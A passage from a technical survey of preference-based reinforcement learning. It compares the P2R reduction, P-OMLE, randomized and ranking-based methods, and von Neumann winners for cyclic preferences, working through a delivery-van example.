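comparisons, and succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The environment's dynamics enter this formula only through g(ε). So if a robot moves in a complicated way but its reward is simple, the algorithm may need a great many episodes but relatively few answers from people.

### Why it works

The proof has four steps.

**The labels are accurate.** After m independent answers, the share of wins is within √(ln(2/δ′)/m) of the true probability, except with probability δ′. P2R picks the label whose predicted probability is closest to the observed share, so this prediction is within twice that distance of the true probability. The link has slope at least α, so an error in the probability becomes at most 1/α times as large an error in the reward. The label is therefore off by at most

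(2/α) √(ln(2/δ′)/m),

and the chosen m makes this at most ε₀/(4√d).

**At most d trajectories need comparisons.** If P2R needs comparisons for τ, two plausible functions disagree about it by at least 2ε₀, so at least one of them, f, is wrong there by ε₀ or more. Because f is still plausible, the square root of its summed squared discrepancies from the earlier labels is at most √β, which is ε₀/2. The square root of the labels' own summed squared errors is at most 0.36ε₀, even for 2d labels. So f's combined error on the earlier queried trajectories, measured the same way, is at most 0.86ε₀, while its error on τ is at least ε₀. This makes τ independent of the earlier trajectories, and by the definition of the eluder dimension there can be at most d such trajectories in a row.

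P2R never drops the true reward function from the set. The data contain at most d labels, each with a squared error of at most ε₀²/(16d), so the total squared error is at most ε₀²/16, which is well below β.

P2R returns a label without comparisons only when all plausible functions agree to within 2ε₀. The true function is one of them, so every label is within 2ε₀ = g(ε) of the truth, whether or not P2R queried the oracle. The algorithm is robust to errors of this size, so it finds an ε-optimal policy in its usual number of episodes.

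The d² in the theorem arises because up to d trajectories each need a number of comparisons proportional to d. With fewer comparisons, small errors in d different labels could add up and exclude the true function from the set.

### Where robustness comes from

For tabular problems, which have a finite list of states and actions and no assumed relation between them, robustness to small reward errors is easy to show. If each step's reward is off by at most ε/(4H), the value of any policy over H steps changes by at most ε/4. An algorithm that finds a policy within ε/2 of the best for the slightly wrong rewards is therefore ε-optimal for the true rewards, since switching to the true rewards changes the value of its policy and of the best policy by at most ε/4 each. The algorithm's guarantee holds for the wrong rewards because a table of them is still a valid table of rewards. With function approximation,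 the wrong rewards might not fit the algorithm's assumptions, so robustness needs a separate proof. Wang and colleagues note that such proofs exist for many algorithms that assume linear structure.

The phrase "no extra episodes" is not quite accurate, because the algorithm has to aim for ε/2 instead of ε to leave room for reward errors. When the number of episodes grows like 1/ε², this means four times as many. If reward errors use up only a tenth of ε instead of half, the number of episodes rises by 23% instead of 300%, but the tolerated error is five times smaller and the number of comparisons 25 times larger.

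Wang and colleagues also give a conversion that makes any algorithm robust to reward errors of up to 1/C, where C is its number of episodes. It replaces each reward r with a random reward that is 2H with probability 1/2 + r/(4H) and −2H otherwise, so the mean is still r. An error in r then changes the probability of each outcome by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(CH). Over C episodes, these factors multiply to at most e, about 2.7, so the errors can increase the probability of failure by at most that factor. An algorithm that fails with probability at most δ/3 without errors therefore fails with probability at most δ with them.

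This argument is neat but of little practical help with P2R. Substituting g(ε) = 1/C into the theorem gives d²C²/α² comparisons, so the number of human comparisons grows with the square of the number of episodes. The claim that the number of comparisons does not depend on the number of episodes therefore requires an algorithm that is much more robust than the general conversion guarantees.

### The price of one label

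How many answers does an accurate label take? Suppose that rewards differ by at most 1, as in the van example. The logistic link is flattest at a difference of 1, where its slope is 0.73 × 0.27, so α is about 0.197. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bound in the proof requires

m = (2/(0.197 × 0.1))² × ln(2/0.05),

or about 38,000 comparisons of the same two trajectories.

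The constants in the proof overstate how many comparisons are needed. The usual normal approximation gives about 2,000 for the same error of 0.1, and the 400 comparisons in the van example give a margin of error of about 0.22. P2R, however, needs an error of ε₀/(4√d), which is usually far smaller than 0.1.

A more awkward problem is that the answers have to be independent. A dispatcher who has just preferred the early delivery will presumably prefer it again when asked a minute later, so the 400th answer adds no information. Wang and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss asking people to rank K trajectories at a time. They show that this can reduce the number of queries by a factor of about K, because one can fill the list with copies of the same two trajectories, but they add that a real person is unlikely to rank each pair of copies independently. The same doubt applies to P2R's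 basic step of repeating a question m times. Asking m different people would avoid the problem, but the share of wins would then partly measure how much people disagree, and the link function would have to describe the whole group.

### Ten states and five actions

For tabular problems, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with UCBVI-BF, an algorithm from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* by Azar, Osband and Munos (2017). UCBVI-BF estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step to compute how much reward it could still collect from each state. Like UCB, it adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is smaller when the possible next states have similar values, because it then matters less which one occurs. Azar and colleagues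 assume that the reward function is known, but say that unknown, noisy rewards pose no real difficulty.

With S states, A actions and comparisons of single state-action pairs, the combination needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. Take 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so that α is again 0.197. Ignoring constants and logarithms, we get

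- episodes: 10³ × 50 / 0.01 = 5 million
- comparisons: 10² × 50² / (0.197² × 0.01) ≈ 650 million.

That is 130 comparisons for each episode. If each took ten seconds, they would take 1.8 million hours in total, or about 900 years of full-time work. So P2R needs no extra episodes (apart from the factor discussed above), but it needs an enormous amount of human labour.

The calculation may overstate how many comparisons the idea behind P2R requires, since a table has only 50 state-action pairs. A simpler wrapper could label each pair once, to within the tolerated error of about ε/H = 0.01, and look the label up afterwards. It would not need the extra factor of d in m, because it infers nothing about one pair from another. This reduces the total to about 13 million comparisons, or 18 years of work. P2R's bound is higher because it has to cover reward classes in which the labels constrain each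 other.

Constants matter as well. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, tightened the constants in the regret bound and found that the original had left out a factor of e. In this example, even their improved bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after several trillion episodes. With d = 50, the constants in the proof of the P2R theorem similarly lead to a requirement of around 20 trillion comparisons. Actual performance is much better. On random problems with three states and three actions, Drago and colleagues' regret curves were clearly flattening within a million episodes. It therefore seems best to use these formulas to see how the required numbers of episodes and comparisons grow, not to estimate how many a particular problem will need.

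### Two simpler approaches

Wang and colleagues compare P2R with two more obvious approaches. One sends everything the algorithm generates to the oracle. This needs no extra episodes, but the workload grows and the algorithm must constantly pause for answers.

The pauses are the more convincing objection, at least for tabular problems. P2R stops at most d times, about 50 in the example, and at each stop different people can give all m answers at once. How much the workload grows depends on the link. Under the logistic link, a single answer is a distorted measure of the reward, so each label would need many answers. Under the linear link, a single answer is noisy but correct on average (Doubler relies on this), so one answer for each of the example's 50 million steps would be enough, up to constants. The slope of the linear link is 1/2, so P2R's bound is 100 million, which is no better. P2R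 compares even worse on larger tables, because its bound grows with the square of SA, while the number of steps grows only in proportion to SA. The lookup wrapper would need about 2 million comparisons, so much labour could be saved, but P2R's theorem does not show this.

The other approach is to learn the whole reward function first, as developers of language models do. Wang and colleagues object that this requires difficult exploration, citing *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies algorithms that explore without seeing any rewards and must then handle any reward they are given. The paper proves that these algorithms need at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. In the example with 10 states, this is also 5 million, so exploring first requires no extra episodes. With 1,000 states, it is 50 billion, compared with 500 million for UCBVI-BF.

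This lower bound applies to algorithms that must be ready for an unlimited number of reward functions. The paper leaves open whether fewer episodes are enough for a small number of functions fixed in advance. A learner with one dispatcher only has to learn one reward function.

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of this kind for rewards that are linear in d features.

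1. Explore without rewards, and build a model of the environment.
2. Use the model to choose pairs of policies whose trajectories differ in ways that the pairs chosen so far do not cover, and run them.
3. Send all the resulting pairs of trajectories to people in one batch.
4. Fit the reward to the answers, and compute the best policy for it.

Ignoring powers of H, this takes about (S²Ad + d²/α²)/ε² pairs of trajectories in tabular problems, but only d²/(α²ε²) comparisons. If each state-action pair has its own feature, then d = SA and the number of comparisons is the same as for P2R, again up to powers of H. People need to be available only once, and the same trajectories can be used later to learn other rewards. When simulation is easy and people's time is scarce, this looks at least as attractive as P2R. Its main weakness is probably the second step, which requires searching over all pairs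 of policies, a problem with no known efficient method in general.

### Fewer comparisons, more training runs

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a different tradeoff. It assumes a logistic link and a reward that is linear in d features. In each round, the method fits the reward to the answers so far, then draws a random reward, with more spread when the fit is less certain. It runs a complete reinforcement learning algorithm on that reward and asks for one comparison between a trajectory from the new policy and one from the previous policy. The randomness makes the method try policies that might be good, without the difficult search over pairs.

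Schlaginhaufen and colleagues estimate that P2R needs about d³/(α²ε²) comparisons in this setting, while their method needs about d³/(αε²). With α = 0.197, their method needs about a fifth as many. But P2R runs the reinforcement learning algorithm once, and their method runs it in every round. If each run needs fresh episodes, their method uses far more episodes in total. One could instead explore thoroughly at the start and reuse the data in every run, but this again requires exploring without rewards. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their method may be demanding in practice.

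A second version collects trajectories in batches and selects the most informative pairs from each batch. In a simulated test, balancing a pole on a cart, the task's own reward function stood in for the human. Over ten runs, this version performed about as well as an algorithm that saw the true reward, and it needed considerably fewer comparisons than the version that asks in every round. Because the task is easy and no people took part, this is only weak evidence about how many fewer comparisons real users would have to make.

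Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also say that P2R does not address the amount of feedback required. This seems too harsh, since P2R requests no feedback on trajectories whose reward it can predict. But when it does request feedback, it repeats the same comparison m times, and many of those repeats might be more useful on different trajectories.

### Beyond tables

The generality of P2R is clearest in problems with too many states to list, where Wang and colleagues apply it to two algorithms, GOLF and OMLE. Both are optimistic, so they act on the most favourable candidate that fits the data. GOLF chooses among functions that estimate the total future reward of each action, and OMLE chooses among models of the environment. OMLE can handle problems in which the learner sees only part of the state. With OMLE, the oracle judges whole trajectories, so the algorithm has to learn from a single reward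 per episode.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. b measures how hard the environment is for GOLF to learn, and p measures how hard it is for OMLE. N is the number of candidate functions or models, and k is the number of exploration policies that OMLE runs per round. For OMLE, the table uses d for the reward class both with and without its shifted copies.

| Algorithm | Tolerated reward error | Episodes | Comparisons |
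|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | ε/H | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
| GOLF | ε/(H√b) | bH⁴ ln N/ε² | bd²H²/(α²ε²) |
| OMLE | ε/√d | H²pk² ln N/ε² + Hdk/ε | d³/(α²ε²) |

In all three rows, the numbers of comparisons and episodes both grow like 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples them. P2R probably doesn't cause this scaling, since Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, a learner with regret of order √T over T rounds needs a number of comparisons proportional to T.

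For GOLF, the number of comparisons also depends on b, the difficulty of the environment. GOLF tolerates only smaller reward errors in harder environments, so P2R needs more comparisons to estimate the reward accurately enough. OMLE best shows the potential of P2R, because its number of comparisons does not depend on the environment at all.

The black-box approach also looks most wasteful with OMLE. The original algorithm assumes a known reward, so Wang and colleagues had to modify it to keep a set of plausible reward functions, those within the tolerated error of every label. P2R already keeps such a set. The combined method therefore estimates twice, first labels from comparisons and then reward functions from labels. P2R accounts for two of the three factors of d in the last row, and the third comes from the label accuracy that the modified OMLE requires. Wang and colleagues attribute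 the cubic dependence on d to the black-box design. It fell to linear when they rewrote OMLE to estimate the reward directly from comparisons.

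## The view that comparisons belong inside the algorithm

When P2R wraps OMLE, it repeats the same comparison many times to make its labels accurate enough. According to the second view, this is wasteful. A single answer already carries information about every candidate reward function, so an algorithm could learn directly from the answers without labels.

Suppose one candidate scores the early delivery 1 higher than the undelivered parcel, and another scores it only 0.2 higher. Under the logistic link, the early delivery wins with probability 0.73 according to the first candidate and 0.55 according to the second. A candidate's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it gives to all the answers so far. If the first candidate is right, the gap between its log-likelihood and the second's grows by 0.07 per answer on average. With 100 candidates, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure,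 a gap of about ln(100 × 1,000/0.05) = 14.5 is enough to discard the second candidate (ignoring constants), which takes roughly 200 answers. These answers can come from many different pairs of trajectories, because their contributions to the gap add up.

### P-OMLE

Wang and colleagues built this idea into OMLE and called the result P-OMLE. It works as follows.

1. Start with every combination of a candidate reward function and a candidate transition model. Run an arbitrary policy once and store its trajectory, τ₀.
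2. Search for the policy π, reward function r and transition model p that together give the highest value of V(π) − r(τ₀), where V(π) is the policy's value according to r and p.
3. Run that policy, and ask the oracle once whether the new trajectory is better than τ₀.
4. Run the exploration policies that go with π (in many settings just π itself) and record the transitions.
5. Drop every reward function whose log-likelihood is too far below that of the best candidate. Do the same for the transition models, using the recorded transitions. Return to step 2.

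Step 2 is optimistic, so if the data are consistent with any chance of a jam between 0.4 and 0.6, the search uses 0.4 when it evaluates the motorway. Subtracting r(τ₀) cancels the unknown constant. Otherwise the search would choose whichever shifted copy of a reward function had the largest constant.

The true reward and transitions stay in the set with high probability. The optimistic estimate is therefore at least as high as the best policy's true advantage over τ₀, and the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most the amount by which the estimate overrates it. This error has two sources. Step 4 gathers data that correct wrong transition probabilities, and step 3 gathers data that correct wrong reward differences. Over T rounds, the reward errors add at most about

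(H/α) √(d T ln M)

to the regret, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. Dividing by T and setting the result equal to ε gives the number of comparisons needed to learn the reward, H²d ln M/(α²ε²).

The table compares this with P2R. As before, p measures how hard the environment is to learn, N is the number of candidate transition models, and k is the number of exploration policies per round.

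| Method | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| P2R with OMLE | H²pk² ln N/ε² + Hdk/ε | d³/(α²ε²) |
| P-OMLE | H²pk² ln N/ε² + H²d ln M/(α²ε²) | same as its episodes |

Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as from cubic to linear in d. This is accurate if M is fixed, but a richer class of rewards usually has more candidates as well as a larger d. Approximating every reward that is linear in d features takes enough candidates that ln M is of order d, which makes the growth quadratic. In that case, P-OMLE's reward term is smaller than P2R's bound only when d exceeds H², or 100 features for ten-step episodes. The factor H² may come from the proof rather than the method, so comparing the bounds doesn't settle which method would need fewer answers in practice.

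P-OMLE also loses the most attractive feature of P2R with OMLE, that the number of comparisons didn't depend on the environment. P-OMLE requests a comparison in every round, even when it is only learning how the environment works. If the dispatcher's preferences are simple but the road network is complicated, most of the answers will be redundant. An obvious fix is to skip the comparison when all plausible reward functions agree about the new trajectory, as P2R does, but the theorem doesn't cover this version.

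P2R needs only one episode to get 400 answers about one trajectory, but P-OMLE needs a new trajectory for each answer. A flat link therefore increases the number of episodes as well as comparisons that P-OMLE needs.

### Keeping the planner and choosing the comparisons

The search in step 2 is also an obstacle because it covers all policies and all plausible models at once. The randomized method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoids this search by leaving the planning to an unmodified reward-based algorithm, as P2R does. Like P-OMLE, it learns from the comparisons by likelihood. It draws a random reward around its current estimate, and with at least some constant probability this reward is optimistic, meaning that the highest value a policy can reach under it is at least as high as under the true reward. The draws are therefore optimistic often enough for the usual argument about optimism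 to work.

Their theorem assumes a logistic link and a reward that is linear in d known features, with bounded weights. It places no restriction on the environment's dynamics, but the planner must be able to find a policy within 1/√T of the best for any reward it receives. The dueling regret over T rounds is then of order

√(d³T/α),

up to logarithmic factors. An earlier randomized method for linear dynamics had d³ where this bound has d^1.5. A variant for pure exploration draws its rewards around zero instead of around the estimate. Its policies may be poor throughout training, but the final policy's shortfall is of order √(d³/(αT)). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both guarantees.

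The regret bound counts only the two policies the method compares in each round, not the episodes the planner uses to find them. A planner that learns by trial and error typically needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes, which is T episodes when ε = 1/√T. If it starts over in each of the T rounds, it needs on the order of T² episodes in total, or about a million for 1,000 rounds. So the bound is most meaningful when planning happens in a simulator and only the compared trajectories have real consequences.

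*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis by Agnihotri (2025), extends the randomization to the transition model. Its algorithm, PSPL, samples both the transition model and the reward from a distribution based on the data so far. PSPL can start from a stored set of comparisons by raters of varying competence. Its guarantee applies to the final policy and holds on average over a prior distribution of problems.

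The more practical version of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method also selects which pairs of trajectories people compare. It represents each pair by the difference x between the two trajectories' features, and keeps a matrix V that starts as a multiple of the identity and grows by xxᵀ with each comparison. The determinant of V measures how much information the comparisons provide about the reward's weights. From each batch of candidate pairs, the method repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most.

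In the van example, the two features are whether the parcel arrived and how many hours ahead of schedule it was. The feature difference is (0, 1.6) between the early and late deliveries, and (1, 1) between the early delivery and the undelivered parcel. If V starts as twice the identity matrix, the method first picks the early-late pair, which raises V's determinant from 4 to 9.1. Repeating that pair would raise it to 14.2, but the early-undelivered pair raises it to 15.7, so the method picks that pair next. P2R would instead repeat its first pair until it had an accurate label.

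A batch ends when the determinant, computed as if people had compared every pair, has grown by a fixed factor. With ten trajectory features, a feature vector of length at most 1, 100,000 rounds and a factor of two, the theorem gives a limit of about 120 batches. People can answer all the questions in a batch at the same time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe this is the first online method to allow parallel answers, but many people could also answer P2R's repeated questions at once. Selection stops as soon as the chosen pairs are as informative as comparing every pair once. In the worst case this saves no questions, and regret is only a constant factor higher than in the version that asks questions every round.

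In the pole-balancing experiment, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also ran a version with batching but no selection, which helps separate the two effects. The version with selection performed better and needed far fewer comparisons, so the saving came from the choice of questions and not just from batching. In every round, they trained the policy for 30 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled five trajectories from each policy to reduce noise.

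### Losses during learning

So far the comparison with P2R has concerned the final policy, because P2R's theorem guarantees only the quality of that policy. It doesn't bound the losses during learning, which matter if the van is delivering real parcels. Dueling regret counts the losses from both trajectories in each comparison.

Wang and colleagues don't bound P2R's dueling regret, but we can derive a rough bound from their theorem. Suppose P2R runs until it has an ε-optimal policy, and the learner then plays that policy against itself for the rest of T rounds. Write Q/ε² for the number of comparisons. The stored trajectory τ₀ comes from a random policy and may be very poor. If it is the undelivered parcel, which falls 0.6 short of the best policy's value, every comparison with it adds 0.3 to the dueling regret, even if the other trajectory is excellent. Up to constants, the total is

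Q/ε² + εT.

Decreasing ε increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when ε is of order (Q/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret of order Q^(1/3) T^(2/3). P2R also uses about 1/ε² episodes for learning, so including them doesn't change the exponent. Ignoring Q and other constants, the regret after a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a method whose regret grows like √T.

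This upper bound applies to one way of using P2R and doesn't show that every wrapper must do as badly. P-OMLE does no better on dueling regret. Its theorem bounds the regret of the new policy in each round by order √T, but the algorithm compares every new trajectory with τ₀. If each comparison adds 0.3 to the dueling regret, that regret grows in proportion to T. The choice of comparator therefore matters more here than whether the method is black-box or white-box. A wrapper could replace τ₀ with better trajectories as learning proceeds, much as Doubler updates its list of opponents.

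It is also doubtful whether showing τ₀ again should count as a loss. The van failed to deliver that parcel once. Showing the dispatcher a record of the trip 400 times takes up the dispatcher's time, but no other customer goes without a parcel. The case for counting it as a loss is stronger when the person making the comparison is also the user. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* defends dueling regret on the grounds that users of a deployed model should be satisfied with both options they see. A chatbot that always showed a bad answer next to a good one would not meet this requirement.

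If only new episodes count, P2R's rate improves. Take a tabular algorithm whose regret is of order √T when it sees rewards, and set ε = 1/√T. Errors in the labels then add at most about εT = √T to the regret, which stays of order √T. The number of comparisons becomes Q/ε² = QT. This is proportional to T, matching the rate in the worst-case lower bound that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite, though Q can be very large.

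### Methods designed for dueling regret

Specialized methods achieve √T even when both trajectories count. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) gave one of the first such guarantees for problems with many steps. They assume a logistic link and a trajectory reward that is linear in d known features. The features may describe the whole trajectory, so the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. Their algorithm, LPbRL, fits the reward weights to the comparison answers. Then, among the policies that could plausibly be best, it runs the pair whose difference is most uncertain, as does the white-box method for duels between policies described earlier.

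When LPbRL must also learn the transitions of an environment with S states and A actions, its dueling regret is of order

(d/α + H²√(SAd) + H^1.5 S√(Ad)) √T.

Pacchiano and colleagues note that the leading d√T term is nearly optimal, given known lower bounds for linear bandits. They also show that if the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, regret measured as lost reward and regret measured as lost probability of winning differ by at most a constant factor.

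LPbRL is hard to compute because it searches over pairs of policies that can depend on the whole history. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, consider this kind of search infeasible and use randomization instead. They assume that rewards and transitions are smooth functions of the state and action, with the degree of smoothness determined by a known kernel, which measures similarity. Their algorithm, PROSTO, fits the reward by regularized logistic regression and adds random noise to encourage exploration. It needs one comparison per round and runs in polynomial time.

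PROSTO's dueling regret over T rounds is of order T to the power

1 − (β − 1)²/(2β(β + 1)),

where β > 1 is larger for smoother functions. For β = 2 the exponent is 0.92, and for β = 10 it is 0.63. It falls below two thirds only when β is above about 7.6, so for rough functions the rate is worse than the T^(2/3) derived for P2R. But P2R needs a reward-based algorithm to wrap. Pavlovic and colleagues know of only one with sublinear regret for all the kernels they study, and it is unclear whether that algorithm can run in polynomial time.

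PROSTO therefore provides an efficient preference-based algorithm for a setting where no efficient reward-based algorithm was available. It also solves the reward-based problem, because a learner that observes rewards can use them to simulate comparisons.

A more general result comes from Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, who prove √T regret for a broad range of function classes. When the transitions and rewards are linear in d features, their bound is of order

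dH√T × max(H^1.5, 1/κ),

where κ is a constant that depends on the problem. This is nearly optimal compared with learning from rewards, apart from factors involving H and κ. They conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient. This is also the conclusion of the first view, but Mao and colleagues reach it with an algorithm built for comparisons.

### Rankings of more than two trajectories

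People could also rank K trajectories at a time. The usual model for this, Plackett-Luce, builds a ranking from the top down. The probability that an item takes the next place is proportional to e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η controls the noise. If η = 1 and a dispatcher ranks an early, an on-time and an undelivered parcel, the early parcel comes first with probability 0.51. The on-time parcel then comes second with probability 0.62, so the ranking from early to on-time to undelivered has probability 0.32. For two items and η = 1, the model reduces to the logistic link.

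Under Plackett-Luce, the results for pairs that share no item are independent. Wang and colleagues use this to save queries. A list with five copies of τ and five of τ₀ contains five separate pairs, so one ranking of ten items supplies five independent comparisons. The 400 comparisons in the van example would take 80 rankings. P2R's bound falls to

d²/(α² g(ε)² min(K, m)),

where m is the number of times P2R would otherwise repeat each comparison. In P-OMLE, rankings reduce only the number of queries needed to learn the reward. The part that comes from learning the transitions stays the same.

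Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank the copies independently, and suspect that the saving is an artefact of the model. A dispatcher who sees five identical early deliveries and five identical undelivered parcels would presumably rank all the early ones first. Treated as independent, five wins out of five suggest a far larger difference in reward than one win does, although the dispatcher has made only one judgment.

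Ranking different items is more realistic. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) studies this for one-step problems with rewards linear in d features. Its algorithm chooses lists of up to K options whose relative rewards are most uncertain on average. If every list has K options, the final policy's shortfall after T rankings is of order d/√(KT). Earlier guarantees got worse as lists grew, in proportion to K² or K³, even though a longer ranking contains more information.

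This method needs about d²/(Kε²) rankings of K items to reach a shortfall of ε. Going from pairs to lists of ten cuts the number of rankings by a factor of five, but each ranking has five times as many items, so people must read about d²/ε² items in total whatever the value of K. Longer lists save effort if most of the work is understanding the question, such as reading a long document before judging its summaries, but the bound implies no saving if most of the work is reading the answers.

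*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows that if people report only the winner of each list, larger lists allow no faster learning than pairs under the same model, so full rankings matter here. Developers of language models already collect them. According to *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank K responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 45 pairs for ten responses. These pairs overlap, so they are not independent, but Lee and colleagues found that treating them as independent was faster to compute and worked better in experiments than fitting the full Plackett-Luce model.

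### Lower bounds on comparisons

The bounds for P2R and P-OMLE give numbers of comparisons that are sufficient. Showing that P2R wastes comparisons also requires a bound on how many are necessary. Lee and colleagues prove that in their setting the shortfall after T rankings is at least of order d/(K√T) in the worst case. For pairs, this means about d²/ε² comparisons are necessary.

For a one-step problem with linear rewards, P2R can tolerate label errors of order ε, and its bound becomes d²/(α²ε²). The settings differ slightly, since P2R may compare options from different situations and Lee and colleagues' method may not. But the two bounds depend on d and ε in the same way, so the only possible inefficiency in this simplest case is the factor 1/α². The extra factor of d appears when P2R wraps OMLE, which tolerates only smaller errors. The resulting cubic bound is also an upper bound, so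 it does not rule out a better black-box wrapper.

*Combinatorial Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback* (Lee and Oh, 2025) proves a lower bound on regret for multi-step problems in which the learner offers several items at each step and sees which one the user chooses. The bound applies to linear dynamics, and the regret of the paper's algorithm nearly matches it.

These are all worst-case results, and easier problems can need far fewer comparisons. Chen and Tan study comparisons collected in advance, with linear rewards, where the goal is to find the best action in each state. The expected shortfall of their method falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, at a rate that depends on how far the best action is ahead of the others. They also prove a lower bound that depends on this lead. When the lead is clear, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows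 only like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the bounds for P2R and P-OMLE.

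## The view that there may be no reward to recover

P2R and P-OMLE use comparisons differently, but both assume that a hidden reward generates the answers. The third view drops this assumption and allows general preferences, so the learner can no longer aim for the policy with the highest reward.

### A table that no reward fits

Suppose the delivery firm has ten dispatchers and three routes. Four dispatchers rank the motorway first, the back road second and a ring road third. Three rank the back road first, then the ring road, then the motorway. The last three put the ring road first, then the motorway, then the back road. If a randomly chosen dispatcher answers each question, the route in the row beats the route in the column with these probabilities:

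| | Motorway | Back road | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motorway** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Back road** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Ring road** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the firm pools its dispatchers' answers, the motorway beats the back road, the back road beats the ring road, and the ring road beats the motorway. No reward fits this cycle under any increasing link function, even though each dispatcher's own answers are consistent. A single person can have cyclic preferences too. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who judges a robot by its position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three.

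The firm can still fit a reward. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the best logistic fit gives the motorway 0.13, the back road 0 and the ring road −0.13. This fit implies that the motorway beats the ring road 57% of the time, but it actually loses 60% of the time. A learner that maximizes the fitted reward will always take the motorway, although six of the ten dispatchers prefer the ring road.

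### The von Neumann winner

Write U(π, π′) for the probability that a trajectory from policy π beats one from policy π′. A von Neumann winner is a policy π* with

U(π*, π′) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π′.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner", but social choice theorists had studied the idea since the 1960s. A von Neumann winner always exists if the learner may randomize. In a game where two players each choose a policy and the player whose trajectory wins gets a point, the minimax theorem guarantees each player a randomized strategy that secures the value of the game against any opponent. Both players have the same options, so the value is 1/2, and a strategy that secures it is a von Neumann winner.

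For a three-way cycle the calculation is short, because each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The back road beats the ring road by 0.2 more than one half, so the motorway's share is proportional to 0.2. The back road's is proportional to 0.1, and the ring road's to 0.2. Dividing by the total gives 40% motorway, 20% back road and 40% ring road. Against a rival who always takes the motorway, this mixture wins with probability

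0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.5,

and the result is the same against the other two routes.

The duality gap measures how far a pair of policies is from this ideal:

gap(π₁, π₂) = max over π of U(π, π₂) − min over π of U(π₁, π).

If both policies are π, the gap is twice the best rival's probability of beating π, minus 1. Always taking the motorway has a gap of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Choosing each route a third of the time has a gap of 0.067, since the motorway beats that mixture 53.3% of the time. The von Neumann winner has a gap of zero, and a policy with a gap of at most ε is an ε-approximate winner.

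Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the usual RLHF method can miss the winner even when a penalty keeps the policy close to a uniform starting model. Their counterexample has three options, which the winner chooses with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Two of its comparisons always come out the same way, so no group of consistent people could produce it, but the same conclusion holds for the dispatchers' table. There, whatever the strength of the penalty, the fitted reward makes the motorway more likely than the back road and the back road more likely than the ring road, whereas the winner uses the back road least. They also show that direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons, has the same problem because it still implicitly assumes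 a reward.

One argument for the von Neumann winner as a goal is that it agrees with the usual goal of maximizing average reward when a reward explains the preferences and the environment is deterministic. If outcomes are random, a policy can win often without earning a high average reward. Wang and colleagues also cite a result that the von Neumann winner is the only rule with two consistency properties. First, if two groups of people have the same winner, merging the groups doesn't change it. Second, near-identical options share the probability that one of them would have had alone.

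Swamy and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that randomizing avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. If six dispatchers prefer the motorway to everything else and four prefer the ring road, the von Neumann winner always takes the motorway. If the split is five to five, every mixture of the two is a winner, including always taking the motorway. The winner has to randomize when there is a cycle, but it doesn't protect minorities in general.

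### Two copies of the environment

To learn a von Neumann winner in a problem with many steps, Wang and colleagues turn the problem into a Markov game, a decision process with more than one player. They take two copies of the environment and give each player control of one. The copies don't interact:

P(next states | states, actions) = P(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

The two players interact only through the reward. When both trajectories are complete, the first player's expected reward is the probability that its trajectory beats the other, and the second player's is one minus that probability.

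Each player's policy may depend only on what happens in that player's own copy. Without this restriction, the second player could see the first van turn onto the motorway, send the second van along the ring road and win 60% of the time. Such a policy would be useless in practice because there is only one van. With the restriction, the players choose from exactly the policies of the original problem. If neither can gain by changing policy alone (a Nash equilibrium), both policies are von Neumann winners.

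This is still a reduction to reward-based learning, because the oracle's answer serves directly as a reward and the solution is a policy for the original problem. However, the target problem has two agents, and each agent's reward depends on what the other does, so guarantees for single-agent algorithms don't cover it. The reduction needs no link function because it never converts a probability into a reward difference.

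### When only the final state matters

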